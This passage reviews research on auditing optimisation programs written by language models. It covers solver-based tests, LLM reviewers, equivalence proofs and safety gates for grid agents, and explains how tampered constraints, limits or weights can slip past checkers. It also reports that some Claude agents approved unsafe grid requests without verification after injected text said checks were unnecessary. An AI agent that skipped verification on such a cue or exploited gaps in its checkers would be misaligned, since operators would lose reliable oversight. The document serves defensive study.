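Without the trusted formulation, the tests can only use the constraints still in the model, and nothing there shows that a deleted row ever existed. The remaining program correctly models a different factory, one with unlimited labour. More material raises its optimal value and lower earnings reduce it, as they should. The tests missed a deleted link in the example of the bakery's three depots for much the same reason.

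The 0.0 per cent figure applies only to the solver-based tests. Li and Hai's separate check for left-out numbers should catch many omitted constraints, including the factory's missing labour limit, if the list of numbers comes from a sound description.

Some errors are easier to detect. If the labour constraint says "at least 100 hours" instead of "at most", the program returns 40 and 40, which uses 120 hours. Raising the figure to 130 makes the program infeasible, because no plan within the other limits uses that much labour. Extra capacity should never make a program infeasible, so the direction test detects the error. Confusing maximise with minimise is even easier to detect, because the checker takes the intended direction from the description.

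Without the trusted formulation, the tests catch less than half as many dropped objective terms. When a model minimises cost, the pricing-out test can raise an item's cost until using the item is no better than banning it. If the model has lost that cost, raising it has no effect, which reveals the error only if the checker knows the cost should be there.

The same approach doesn't work for earnings. Setting a product's earnings to zero is not the same as banning it, because the factory might have to make it for another reason. If each unit of the second product had to ship with a unit of the first, for example, the factory would keep making the first even if it earned nothing. A test that required the two cases to match would then flag a correct model.

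### Why the tests miss a consistently wrong number

Suppose the program multiplies the labour limit by ten, so it uses 1,000 hours when the data give 100. If the checker raises the 100 to 110, the program uses 1,100. It behaves like a correct model of a factory with ten times as much labour. Its response has the right direction and curvature, and zero hours in the data still gives zero hours in the program. Li and Hai prove that this holds for every test that changes only that number, provided the checker relies on the model itself for its certificates.

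Using 105 hours instead of 100 is the same error with a factor of 1.05. It passes all the tests on the factory, even with the trusted formulation. Even if the swap test applied, it wouldn't help, because it exchanges the two products' numbers, and labour is shared between them.

The swap test can catch a wrong number that applies to only one product. Suppose neither product has a cap, and the program multiplies the first product's earnings by ten. It plans 50 units of the first product at 400 each and reports 20,000. After the swap, the first product earns 30 and takes one hour. The program counts 300 for each unit, plans 80 units and reports 24,000. A correct model would report 2,600 both times.

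This test accounts for nearly all the detections in the row for numbers multiplied by ten. It needs no trusted formulation when it can be seen from the model alone that two items have the same role, so the detection rate is almost the same in both settings. But the test can't be used on the factory as it stands because of the cap, and a weight of 61 on the first product goes undetected.

The tests also don't detect when someone multiplies every weight by the same factor, but this change is harmless. They don't detect the redundant constraints that Li and Hai added because those constraints don't affect the optimum at any of the settings the tests try.

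The missing cap does affect the optimum once the factory has more than 120 hours of labour. The tests still can't detect the error, because the program's results are consistent with a correct model of a factory without a cap. ReLoop's threshold test would catch it, because lowering the cap doesn't change the optimal value.

A company with a complete trusted formulation can also take the simpler route of solving it and auditing the plan against the result. The detection rates with a trusted formulation therefore apply to companies that have less need of these tests, which would mainly help them find errors that haven't yet affected the plan.

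### Mutants that keep the correct value

Li and Hai checked how often the obvious test, comparing a model's optimal value with a known answer, would miss an error. They used eight of their error types, leaving out the number multiplied by ten, the doubled objective and the redundant constraint. Of the 5,545 mutants with these errors, 23.8 per cent still had the correct optimal value. The solver-based tests, with the trusted formulation, caught 40.4 per cent of those.

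The share of mutants that kept the correct value depends heavily on the type of error. It was highest for omitted constraints, at the 42 per cent already mentioned. It was about a third when two items' rates were swapped, 5 per cent when an inequality was reversed and 1 per cent when maximise was confused with minimise.

In a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues made 12,831 edited models and proved that 10,781 of them differed from the original in which plans were feasible or how those plans ranked. Comparing optimal values would have missed 43.8 per cent of those 10,781. It would have missed 53.5 per cent of the dropped constraints, 62.7 per cent of the altered coefficients and 63.6 per cent of the removed whole-number requirements.

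In one example, a problem asks how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. The language model's formulation requires at least as many planes as boats, but its code requires at least as many boats as planes. The best plan is to make 89 trains and nothing else, worth 623, so the error doesn't affect the answer, and ReLoop accepted the program with full confidence. If boats became more profitable, the two versions could produce different plans.

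Comparing optimal values would have missed 36.5 per cent of the tightened limits. Zhang and colleagues didn't test loosened limits, the kind that matters here. In a linear program, if tightening a limit by some amount leaves the optimal value unchanged, loosening it by the same amount does too, because each further unit of a resource is worth no more than the one before. Loosened limits may therefore keep the correct value at least as often, but most of the models in this experiment involved whole numbers, for which that argument can fail.

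### When a language model assigns the roles

The false-positive rate of 0.0 per cent depends on giving each number the right role. In the main experiment, the roles came from NL4OPT's official annotations. A company would more likely have a language model extract them from the description.

Li and Hai tried this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which extracted the roles and wrote the programs. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 programs that had the correct optimal value. A language model reviewed each flag, and people then checked the doubtful cases and a sample of the others. In 119 cases the program matched the description and the extracted information was wrong. Another 31 programs had a fault that the flag didn't identify, and only five flags identified the fault.

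A common mistake was to label a rate as a capacity or a requirement. If someone labels the first product's two hours per unit as a capacity, raising that number should improve the optimal value under the direction test. But raising it to three hours lowers the optimal value from 2,600 to 2,500, so the test flags a correct program.

Li and Hai therefore tried skipping a test when the program's use of a number didn't fit the number's assigned role. This cut the flags on programs with the correct value from 155 to 13, but it also cut the share of wrong programs detected from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. If an attack made a program put a number in the wrong place, this rule could make the checker skip the test that would have exposed the error.

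With DeepSeek-V4-flash, a stronger language model, nearly all the NL4OPT programs had the correct value, and the tests flagged only one program under the same rule. Li and Hai also compared their tests with language-model judges. The best judge found more errors than the tests but raised some false alarms.

### Applying the rates to tampering

The omitted constraints directly match one of the alterations an attacker might make, but the other two have only rough equivalents. None of the error types raises a limit modestly, such as from 100 hours to 105. The closest to a changed weight are multiplying one number by ten and dropping an objective term, both much cruder than raising a weight from 40 to 61. The size of the factor does not affect the tests that change only one number, but it could affect how often a swap noticeably changes the optimal value.

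The word problems are also short, while a real planning model may have thousands of constraints. Li and Hai tested larger artificial problems, which they built so that the necessary certificates exist. In these problems, the tests caught 78.0 per cent of 313 mutants with detectable types of error. Real models won't always have these certificates, since even the two-product factory lacks one for labour.

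More importantly, nobody chose the errors to avoid detection, so the 42.9 per cent detection rate for omitted constraints is not an attacker's chance of being caught. The 270 omissions with a certificate were certain to be found, while most of the others went undetected, so the average is a poor guide to any particular constraint. A company would learn more by checking which of its own important constraints have certificates.

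False alarms may still be worth accepting if a missed error is expensive enough. On the programs that the small model wrote for four benchmarks, the threshold test produced 3,508 flags and Li and Hai's tests produced 1,094. Li and Hai calculate that the threshold test becomes cheaper once using a wrong model costs at least 1.75 times as much as reviewing a flag. Using a tampered production plan could easily cost more than 1.75 times as much as a review.

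However, about two-thirds of the programs in that sample had the wrong value, and tampering is presumably much rarer. If someone had tampered with one model in 1,000 and the rest were correct, a test that flags 54.9 per cent of correct models would produce almost 550 false alarms, and reviewers would have little reason to take the one real warning seriously.

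## Test suites and language-model reviewers

Solver-based tests check how the optimum responds to a change, so they can be written without knowing the right answer. Tests can also use cases simple enough to solve by hand, such as a factory with no labour, which should make nothing.

Software developers have long tested ordinary programs this way. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, had language models write such tests for optimisation models.

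### Tests written from the description

Their system has four agents. The first reads the problem description and decides the format of the answer, such as a number of units for each product. The second writes tests from the description and this format, without using the model. The third writes an optimisation model, and the system runs the tests on it. If the model fails, the second and third agents start again, until a model passes or the attempts run out. This took between two and three rounds on average. The fourth agent makes a mutant by altering one constraint, to check whether the tests can detect the error.

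The tests see only the answer and not the formulas, so two correct models with different formulas can both pass.

Zadorojniy and colleagues tried this on about 100 word problems, with two runs for each. The tests detected 76 per cent of the mutants when OpenAI's o1-preview did all the work, and 69 per cent when the weaker GPT-4o wrote the models. Newer language models would probably write better tests. The results don't separate removed constraints and raised limits from other errors, and one of the examples lowers a limit from 8 to 7 instead of raising it. All the errors were in constraints, so the figures don't cover altered objective weights.

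Zadorojniy and colleagues also ran tests on nine models that a different combination of language models had written. Both incorrect models failed the tests, one because it had a reversed inequality and the other because it allowed fractions of indivisible items, but so did two of the seven correct models. Nine models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, especially because the researchers chose problems on which the models disagreed with the published answers.

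A model can also pass its tests and be wrong. The process normally stops only when a model passes, but the researchers judged only 87 of 97 final models correct. The agent that writes the model sees the tests, and it may misread the description in the same way as the test writer.

A test suite finds a missing constraint only if the correct answer to one of its cases depends on that constraint. To find the factory's missing cap, for example, a test would have to use different numbers, such as 140 hours of labour.

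Raised limits are harder to catch because a test supplies its own numbers. Suppose a test gives the factory 50 hours of labour, so the right plan is 50 units of the second product. If somebody has written a limit of 105 into the code, the program uses that instead of 50 and fails the test. But if the 105 is in this week's data, the program passes, because the test never uses that figure. To catch this change, somebody has to compare the week's data with a trusted source.

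### Why the theoretical guarantee is weaker for tampering

Zadorojniy and colleagues prove that tests detect a change to a randomly chosen constraint with a probability at least equal to the share of constraints that bind, which would be two-thirds for the factory. The proof assumes that changing a binding constraint makes the true optimal plan infeasible, but removing a constraint or raising a limit never does that. The two-thirds figure still holds for removals in the factory if the tests compare optimal values, because removing the labour or material constraint raises the optimal value. However, an attacker could choose to remove the cap, which these tests would never detect.

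They also argue that altering more constraints never makes detection less likely. This assumes that a mutant the tests already reject stays rejected after a further change, but two changes can cancel out. Suppose the labour limit rises to 110 hours and the material limit falls to 75 kilograms. The best plan becomes 35 and 40, worth 2,600, the same as the true optimal value. A test that compares only optimal values would catch either change alone but miss them together. An audit of the plan would still show that it uses ten hours more labour than allowed.

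### Plans that break exactly one rule

Luo and colleagues test a program's constraints without relying on its optimum. They add constraints that fix a given plan, replace the objective with a constant so that no plan is better than another, and run the solver to check whether the plan is feasible. A correct program must allow a workable plan and rule out any plan that breaks a rule.

The table applies this to the factory, using one workable plan and four that each break a single rule.

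| Plan | Rule it breaks | True program | Labour removed | Cap removed | Labour limit raised to 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | None | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |
| 40 and 30 | Labour (110 hours) | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| 21 and 59 | Labour (101 hours) | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible | Feasible |
| 45 and 5 | Cap (45 units) | Infeasible | Infeasible | Feasible | Infeasible |
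| 10 and 75 | Material (85 kilograms) | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible | Infeasible |

Removing the cap leaves the optimum at 20 and 60, so comparing optimal values does not detect the change. The plan of 45 and 5 is far from optimal, but only the cap rules it out. If the program allows this plan, the cap is missing or too high.

Each plan should break only one rule. A plan of 50 and 20 exceeds both the cap and the labour limit, so a program without the cap would still reject it because of labour, and the test would miss the error.

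If removing a rule would allow new plans, some plan breaks only that rule. If no such plan exists, the other constraints already imply the rule, and its absence does no harm until the numbers change. For example, 80 hours of labour already limit the factory to 40 units of the first product, so the auditor would need a case with more labour to test for the cap.

### When such a plan exposes a raised limit

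A plan exposes a raised limit only if the false limit allows it. A limit of 105 hours allows the plan of 21 and 59, which needs 101 hours, but not the plan of 40 and 30, which needs 110, so only the first plan exposes it. If a program allows 20 and 60 but rules out 21 and 59, its labour limit must be at least 100 hours and less than 101. An auditor can narrow this range further, down to the solver's numerical tolerance.

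Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a limit was present, not whether its value was exactly right. In one example, a workable route carries a load of 14.5 and an overloaded version carries 18.0. They set the van's capacity at 17.48, 85 per cent of the way from the first load to the second. The overloaded route exceeds that capacity by 3 per cent, so the test can't detect a smaller increase in the limit.

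The capacity was chosen to suit the two routes, and the problem description was then generated from it. An auditor checking an existing program should instead leave its limits unchanged and test plans that fall just inside and just outside the true limits. Changing the program's limits to suit the test may overwrite the altered number.

These tests can't detect a reweighted objective, because they remove the objective. Luo and colleagues therefore also compare the program's optimal value with a reference program's. Both checks would still pass the factory program with weights of 55 and 20, which has the true optimal value but the wrong plan.

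### Routing programs with the right optimal value

Vehicle routing is a good test for this method because the programs have many constraints that are easy to omit. For example, a van must start from a depot, but a faulty program may allow a closed loop of three customers that no van can reach. If the program's optimal plan contains no such loop, the optimal value is still correct.

Luo and colleagues collected 7,347 programs, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, whose optimal values matched the reference. Of these, 550 (7.5 per cent) failed the tests with fixed plans. In 100 cases the program ruled out a workable plan, and in the other 450 it allowed a plan that broke a rule:

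- 268 allowed a plan that left out a customer or contained a loop with no depot.
- 75 allowed a plan that exceeded a limit on load, compartment capacity or distance.
- 56 allowed a van to arrive outside a customer's time window.
- 51 allowed visits in the wrong order, or a pickup and its delivery in different vans.

If the test specifies only which customer follows which, the solver may split an overloaded route among several vans and find a feasible plan. The researchers therefore require the same van to travel every leg between customers on a route.

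They used the tests mainly to train a small language model to write routing programs. With the tests, the model solved 93.0 per cent of a set of 700 problems, compared with 89.0 per cent without them.

The method needs a trusted reference program to confirm which plans are workable. Experts also had to write a template for each kind of routing problem and design 12 ways to break a plan. Luo and colleagues note that they haven't tried the method outside routing, and that it may miss errors that arise only when several constraints interact.

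A company could start with its own records. Past plans that worked should be feasible if they satisfy the current limits, and an experienced planner can probably list several plans that would fail. But the work grows with the number of constraints. A yearly plan with a labour limit for each week needs a separate test for each week, because a plan that breaks the limit in week 12 doesn't reveal that the limit for week 30 is missing.

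### Reviewers that read the model

A language model can also review the program by comparing it with the description. If the description gives a labour limit and the program has none, the model may detect the omission without solving the program.

Li and colleagues' system, OptArgus, divides this work among several agents. A coordinator reads the description, the formulation and the code, then selects which of four specialist agents to run. The specialists check the objective, the variables, the constraints, and whether the code matches the formulation. Software then merges the findings, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. The researchers compared OptArgus with a single reviewer that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same list of 83 error types but did everything in one step.

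| Measure | Single reviewer | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| No finding on a correct model (484 models) | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Right broad category named first (1,266 mutants) | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Exact error type named first (same mutants) | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| Findings per mutant | 2.15 | 1.22 |
| F1 score for any error (6,292 natural outputs) | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| F1 score for constraint errors (same outputs) | 0.504 | 0.579 |
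| F1 score for objective errors (same outputs) | 0.404 | 0.541 |

An F1 score combines the share of real errors that a reviewer finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The natural outputs are complete optimisation models, each with a formulation and code, that 13 language models wrote without deliberate errors. Li and colleagues left out stronger systems such as GPT-5.4 because those systems made too few mistakes on these problems.

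The clearest gain is that the share of correct models wrongly flagged fell from 51.7 to 14.7 per cent. Naming the exact error type matters less for detecting tampering, because a warning that something is wrong with the constraints would already be useful.

Li and colleagues don't report separate detection rates for missing constraints, weakened limits or wrong objective weights. The 257 mutants with constraint errors include constraints that are too strict as well as too weak. The closest figures are the F1 scores for natural errors, and the score for objectives is based on only 92 faulty models.

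A weight of 61 instead of 40 doesn't fit neatly into any of the 18 types of objective error. The nearest type concerns priorities among several goals, such as cost and emissions. The single reviewer could therefore miss the change, because it is instructed to report nothing if it can't choose an exact type.

The results also depend heavily on the instructions. Removing the specialists' detailed guidance lowered the F1 score for objective errors from 0.541 to 0.020. With a different language model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus still raised fewer false alarms than the single reviewer, but its lead in naming the exact error type nearly disappeared (36.9 against 36.8 per cent).

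*TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places reviews earlier in the process. Its system turns the description into a list of facts and interpretations, then into a formulation, and finally into code. A language model reviews the result of each stage and can send it back for revision. If the labour limit is on the list of facts but not in the formulation, the reviewer has a good chance of catching the omission before the system writes any code. But the number of review rounds is limited, and if the reviewer still hasn't accepted the list or the formulation after the last round, the system moves on to the next stage anyway.

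### Reviewers and solver-based tests on the same models

*Falsification-Based Verification* compares reviewers directly with solver-based tests. Li and Hai used 132 mutants, 12 for each of their 11 error types, and 60 correct models. Each reviewer saw the problem description and a plain statement of the program, and had to judge whether the program was correct.

| Checker | Mutants flagged | Correct models flagged |
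|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's solver-based tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |
| ReLoop's threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five verdicts | 93.2% | 11.7% |

Li and Hai chose the 60 correct models from those that had already passed the solver-based tests, so the 0.0 per cent for these tests is not new evidence.

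Twenty-four of the mutants have a doubled objective or a redundant constraint, the harmless changes that the solver-based tests do not flag. The best reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-flash with five votes, flagged 18 of the 24. These flags count as successes in the table, but a company might regard them as false alarms.

Among the other 108 mutants, the best reviewer caught 105 and the solver-based tests caught 63. Together they caught 106 (98.1 per cent), only one more than the reviewer alone. The main benefit of combining them is that 63 of the 106 detections come with a proof, so a company can act on those first and treat the reviewer's other findings as advisory. All seven false alarms on correct models were among the advisory findings.

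The reviewer missed only three of the 108 mutants, so it must have caught at least nine of the 12 with an omitted constraint and at least nine of the 12 in which one number was ten times too large. The solver-based tests catch no omitted constraints without a trusted formulation, and most of them can't detect the tenfold error. The reviewer's results are encouraging, but the samples are small.

False alarms were more common in a larger experiment, in which the same language model reviewed 5,769 programs written by a small model. It flagged 96.5 per cent of those with the wrong optimal value, but also 35.6 per cent of those with the right one. Some programs in the second group were faulty, since a faulty program can still produce the right value. Somebody still has to examine each of these flags without a proof from the reviewer.

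### What this means for tampering

The reviewers looked for ordinary modelling errors, which nobody had tried to justify. A tampered program, however, might come with a plausible reason for its missing constraint or higher limit. Li and Hai gave their reviewers only the description and the program, without comments or explanations from the language model that wrote it. That seems a sensible precaution, but it doesn't help if the description itself is false.

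The size of a change may matter less to a reviewer than to a manager, who might find 105 hours as believable as 100. The reviewer only has to notice that the description gives a different number. No published comparison appears to test whether reviewers catch such small differences, which would probably be harder to spot in long descriptions with hundreds of figures.

Li and Hai report that the stronger reviewers were as confident in their false accusations as in their correct ones, so an auditor can't use confidence to decide which accusations to check.

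An auditor can often check a reviewer's finding with a plan that breaks one rule. Suppose the reviewer reports that the factory's cap of 40 units is missing. The auditor fixes the plan at 45 and 5 and runs the solver. If the program allows that plan, the reviewer is right, and anyone can confirm that 45 exceeds the cap. If the program rules the plan out, the reviewer may have overlooked where the cap is stored, such as in the bounds on x. The auditor can check a suspected raised limit with a plan just above the true limit, but still needs a trusted price list to check for a wrong objective weight.

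## When the checker reads the same corrupted source

A reviewer can find a wrong limit by comparing the program with the description, but only if the description is right. Suppose someone has changed the factory's labour limit from 100 hours to 105 in a note in the company's files. The language model copies the figure correctly, and the solver returns the plan of 25 and 55, which needs five hours more than the factory has.

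A checker that takes its requirements from the same corrupted note will approve the plan. An audit finds that the plan uses 105 of the 105 hours allowed. A search of the note for the program's numbers finds the 105, and a language-model reviewer finds that the program and the note agree. The solver-based tests in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* don't help either, because they rely on the description.

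The checker misses the other two alterations for the same reason. If someone deletes the labour limit from the note, the checker has no labour limit to look for, and the plan of 40 and 40 passes. If someone changes the first product's entry in the price list to 61, the checker will confirm that 40 and 20 is the best plan. In all three cases the program accurately models a false description, so adding more checkers that read the same documents won't expose the change.

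### A safety gate for solar power

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how much protection a check loses when it uses the same evidence as the system it checks. In the study, an AI agent asks to let some of the many solar installations on a local electricity grid export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A program called a gate simulates the result and approves the request only if every voltage stays within 5 per cent of its nominal value.

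Xia simulated a standard test grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. A hidden model supplied the true voltages, while the gate used the operator's records and an estimate of the grid's state. The attacker could falsify the data that the solar installations report, but not the data from the operator's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. There are few other readings to check the solar data against, so coordinated false values shift the estimate but hardly affect the results of the usual tests for bad data.

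The study used 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit. The gate would have rejected 99 per cent of the unsafe requests in the attack test without an attack, but it approved 95 per cent of them when given the false data.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
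| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Reading the solar data a second time | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing the estimate with four smart meters | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculating from four smart meters | 3% | 21% |
| Recalculating, plus a trial step | 3% | 22% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy. The gate takes a smart meter's voltage reading, adds the rise that the request should cause, and compares the sum with the limit. The trial step carries out a quarter or half of the request first, to see whether the voltages respond as predicted. The check rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, but all of them were within 1 per cent of the limit. According to Xia, it almost never rejects safe requests further from the limit.

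The difference between comparing and recalculating also matters for optimisation models. A comparison has to allow for ordinary measurement error, and an attacker can keep the false change within that allowance. Suppose the factory's payroll records, which nobody copied from the note, give 100 hours of labour. A check that the two sources agree to within 5 per cent accepts the note's 105 hours, but an audit that ignores the note and compares the plan's 105 hours directly with payroll's 100 rejects the plan.

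Averaging the two sources would give 102.5 hours and leave half of the false increase in place. Xia tested a similar combination by feeding the four meter readings into the state estimate. When both methods were set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the combined estimate approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests and the direct recalculation approved 8 per cent.

### Where each number comes from

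Xia uses "provenance" to mean the channels and records that a piece of evidence depends on. Getting the limit from an independent source is not enough if the rest of the calculation depends on the corrupted one. Suppose the note gives the right limit of 100 hours but lists 1.8 hours per unit of the first product instead of 2. The solver again returns 25 and 55, which appears to fit the limit because 1.8 × 25 + 55 = 100. An auditor who gets the limit from payroll but the hours per unit from the note will approve the plan, although it needs 105 hours.

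Xia's gate had the same weakness. The meter readings were independent, but the predicted voltage rise still depended partly on the solar data. Attacks designed against this version of the gate got 87 per cent of unsafe requests through. When Xia calculated the rise from the operator's own settings, the figure fell to 20 per cent. That is still far above the 3 per cent for attacks aimed at the ordinary gate, so the lower figure overstates how well the remedy works against an informed attacker.

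Two sources can also inherit the same mistake. If the records assign a solar installation to the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the simulation will be wrong and people will misinterpret the smart meter data. In such cases, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests, and the full remedy still approved 12 per cent. Similarly, in the factory, a payroll figure can't be used to check the note if somebody copied the figure from it.

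Xia also tested Claude models as the agent, with access to the smart meters. The models usually read the meters unprompted, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack caused a violation. When the attack came with a note that verification was unnecessary, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The gate outside the agent would have blocked all three. In a later test, the agents could call the gate themselves and did so in at least 93 per cent of cases. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved.

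### What a separate simulation has to trust

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes another gate for grid agents. It assumes a different attacker, who controls text that the agent reads, such as a work order, but not the gate's data. Before any command reaches the grid, the gate runs it in a separate simulation and checks for overloaded lines, cut-off areas, breached generator limits and excessive power cuts to customers.

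Rafy tested it on a 14-bus grid with commands from a random source, set to choose an unsafe command 84 per cent of the time when under attack. The source produced 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A format check released all 421 and a filter for suspicious text released 210, while the simulation released none. But the same simulation decided which commands counted as unsafe, so, as Rafy acknowledges, this result shows only that the software follows its own rules.

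The more informative test introduced errors into the simulation. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the loads, the gate accepted 5.6 per cent of unsafe commands. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent below those in the simulation, it accepted 30.1 per cent. The second case is the closest match to a raised limit, because each rating in the simulation was 25 per cent above its true value.

Rafy says the gate relies on its own software, the estimate of the grid's current state, the network model, the configured limits, and the controls that stop an agent from bypassing it. A false rating in a work order can't affect this gate unless the simulation takes its ratings from that work order, in which case the gate will approve the overload. Rafy also notes that such a gate doesn't check whether the operator's objective is legitimate, so it would pass a safe but needlessly expensive dispatch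 from a reweighted objective.

### Matching a program against a trusted one

Sometimes the trusted reference is a complete optimisation model, such as the last version that a specialist approved. The simplest check compares it line by line with the model being checked. This finds a missing labour row, a limit raised to 105 or a weight changed to 61, even if the change doesn't affect this week's plan. It also flags harmless changes, such as rewriting the labour constraint in minutes as 120x + 60y ≤ 6,000, which changes all three numbers without changing the meaning.

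*ORGEval* compares models by turning each one into a graph. The factory's graph has two nodes for the products, labelled with their weights, and three for the constraints, labelled with their limits. Five links carry the coefficients, such as the 2 between labour and the first product. If two graphs match, the models are the same apart from names and order. The method doesn't solve the models, so it took about half a minute on problems that no solver had yet solved.

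Any of the three alterations would change the factory's graph. But *ORGEval* fills both models with the same random data before comparing them, so it would detect a limit of 105 written into the code but not one in this week's data file. It also treats a model with an added slack variable, which measures the unused part of a limit, as different from the original.

Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026), in *SOVER*, check whether two programs mean the same thing, even if they are written differently. Their software first looks for a plan that one program allows and the other forbids. If the factory's cap is missing, 45 and 5 is such a plan. If the software finds none, it looks for two plans that the objectives rank in opposite orders. Doubling both weights passes because it doesn't change how any plans rank. Changing the first product's weight to 50 fails, even though the best plan is still 20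 and 60, because the altered objective ranks 40 and 20 above 0 and 80 and the true one doesn't. If the search proves that no counterexample of either kind exists, the programs are equivalent.

The table shows how many of 243 pairs each method judged correctly. Only the last change alters the problem.

| Change to the model | Exact text comparison | Graph matching | SOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective rescaled | 0 | 243 | 242 |
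| Slack variables added | 42 | 51 | 241 |
| Part of the objective moved into a constraint | 0 | 0 | 243 |
| Variables replaced by linear expressions | 0 | 51 | 243 |
| Constraint dropped that didn't affect the optimum | 243 | 243 | 241 |

The graph test in this comparison accepted rescaled objectives, which would count as changes under *ORGEval*'s definition. The cruder methods caught every dropped constraint, so a company that rarely reformulates its models could reasonably use one and check each difference by hand. Their false alarms would soon become a nuisance for a company whose language model writes the program from scratch every week.

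*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) reports separately whether a program's feasible set matches the reference's or is looser or tighter, and whether the two objectives rank plans the same way. This would help an auditor tell a reweighted objective from a removed constraint or a raised limit, which can loosen the feasible set. Zhu and Xu's version of *ORGEval*'s test rejected 51 programs whose feasible sets they had proved equal to the reference's, though some of these programs may have had different objectives.

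Before comparing two programs, the software has to match their variables. For programs written by GPT-5.4, Zhu and Xu's system found a possible match in 277 cases but settled the comparison of feasible sets in only 114. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal use a language model to propose the matches, and warn that their search can become exponentially slower on industrial models with thousands of constraints and whole-number variables. A company could avoid much of this matching problem by fixing the variable names in advance.

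### Proof for all possible data

*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) proves two models equivalent for every possible set of data. An AI agent translates both models into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tries to prove that one is a valid reformulation of the other. The proof must show how to convert any feasible plan for either model into a feasible plan for the other. A plan's value in one model must also be a strictly increasing function of the converted plan's value in the other, so a rescaled objective passes.

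FLARE classified all 54 pairs in its main test correctly, at an average of $1.18 and just under seven minutes per pair. The researchers also applied it to 43 constraints that an earlier AI system had added to models to speed up solving. That system had accepted each one because the optimal value stayed the same on a few test cases. FLARE found no proof for five of them, and the researchers confirmed by hand that those five can rule out valid plans.

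A missing proof doesn't necessarily mean that a model is wrong. With a weaker language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, FLARE's accuracy fell to 79.6 per cent, partly because it failed to prove valid reformulations. FLARE may also reject a harmless change that removes only plans nobody would choose. An auditor would have to hold back any program without a proof until someone had looked at it.

The proof covers the formulation but not the data. If both programs refer to the labour limit as L, they are equivalent for every value of L, including 105. The proof can therefore detect that someone removed a constraint from the code, but not that a number in the data is false.

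As with RPX, an auditor also needs to check the conversion between plans. With the factory's numbers fixed, the program without the labour constraint would satisfy FLARE's definition, because each of its plans can be paired with a plan for the true program worth 13/14 as much (the ratio of 2,600 to 2,800). Robbins and colleagues avoid such trivial cases by applying the definition only to problems that are hard to solve. A proof for all possible data would also rule out this case, because the ratio changes with the amount of labour. Still, an auditor who wants to use the solver's plan as it stands should insist on a conversion that leaves every plan unchanged.

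### Is a full reference worth having?

An obvious objection is that a company with a complete and correct model for this week's problem could solve that model and would not need a language model to write another. *Falsification-Based Verification* makes the same point about comparisons with a human-written model, which presuppose "the artifact whose absence defines the problem".

The objection has less force when the language model's job is to make a trusted but slow model faster, which is FLARE's intended use. It is a serious problem when the language model works from a new description each time. The best reply is probably that the reference doesn't have to be complete, and a short list of hard limits and approved weights may be enough. A year-long plan could have thousands of constraints that just carry stock from one week to the next, and only a few dozen limits that matter.

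The reply works well for a removed constraint if the constraint is on the list, because any plan that gains from the removal will break the listed limit. But the list must also include the hours each product needs, or the auditor can't calculate how much labour a plan uses. In the two-product factory, that list contains nearly the whole program.

An auditor with a separate list of limits catches a raised limit just as reliably, because the auditor doesn't use the program's figure. The list is hard to keep current when the labour limit changes every week.

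An auditor with the approved weights can easily spot a reweighted objective, such as a weight of 61 where 40 was approved. Measuring the resulting loss is harder if the auditor's list of constraints is short. If the list contains only the labour limit, the lowest ceiling the auditor can prove is 3,000, from 100 units of the second product. The plan of 40 and 20 units is worth 2,200, so the auditor can say only that the loss is at most 800. Adding the material limit lowers the ceiling to 2,600 and gives the true loss of 400.

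The reply fails when a rule was never listed. Suppose the second product needs cold storage, and the factory has room for only 50 units. The best plan is then 25 units of the first product and 50 of the second, worth 2,500. The storage rule appears only in a maintenance note, and someone deletes the rule. The solver now returns 20 and 60, worth 2,600. This plan respects every listed limit and uses the approved weights, and a dual certificate from the list proves that no plan can be worth more under those limits. If the ten units without storage spoil, the factory earns only 2,300.

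Comparing the program with last month's approved version would reveal the missing row, even though the rule was never on the list. The comparison doesn't work if the rule is new and the deleted sentence was its only record. A language model might guess that a chilled product needs storage space, but it couldn't know that the limit is 50. The FLARE study included a method that asks a language model for a verdict without a proof. When the model had to supply unstated assumptions itself, the method's accuracy fell from 100 to 93 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and from 96 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

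The people most likely to catch the storage problem in advance are the warehouse staff, if somebody shows them the plan before production starts.
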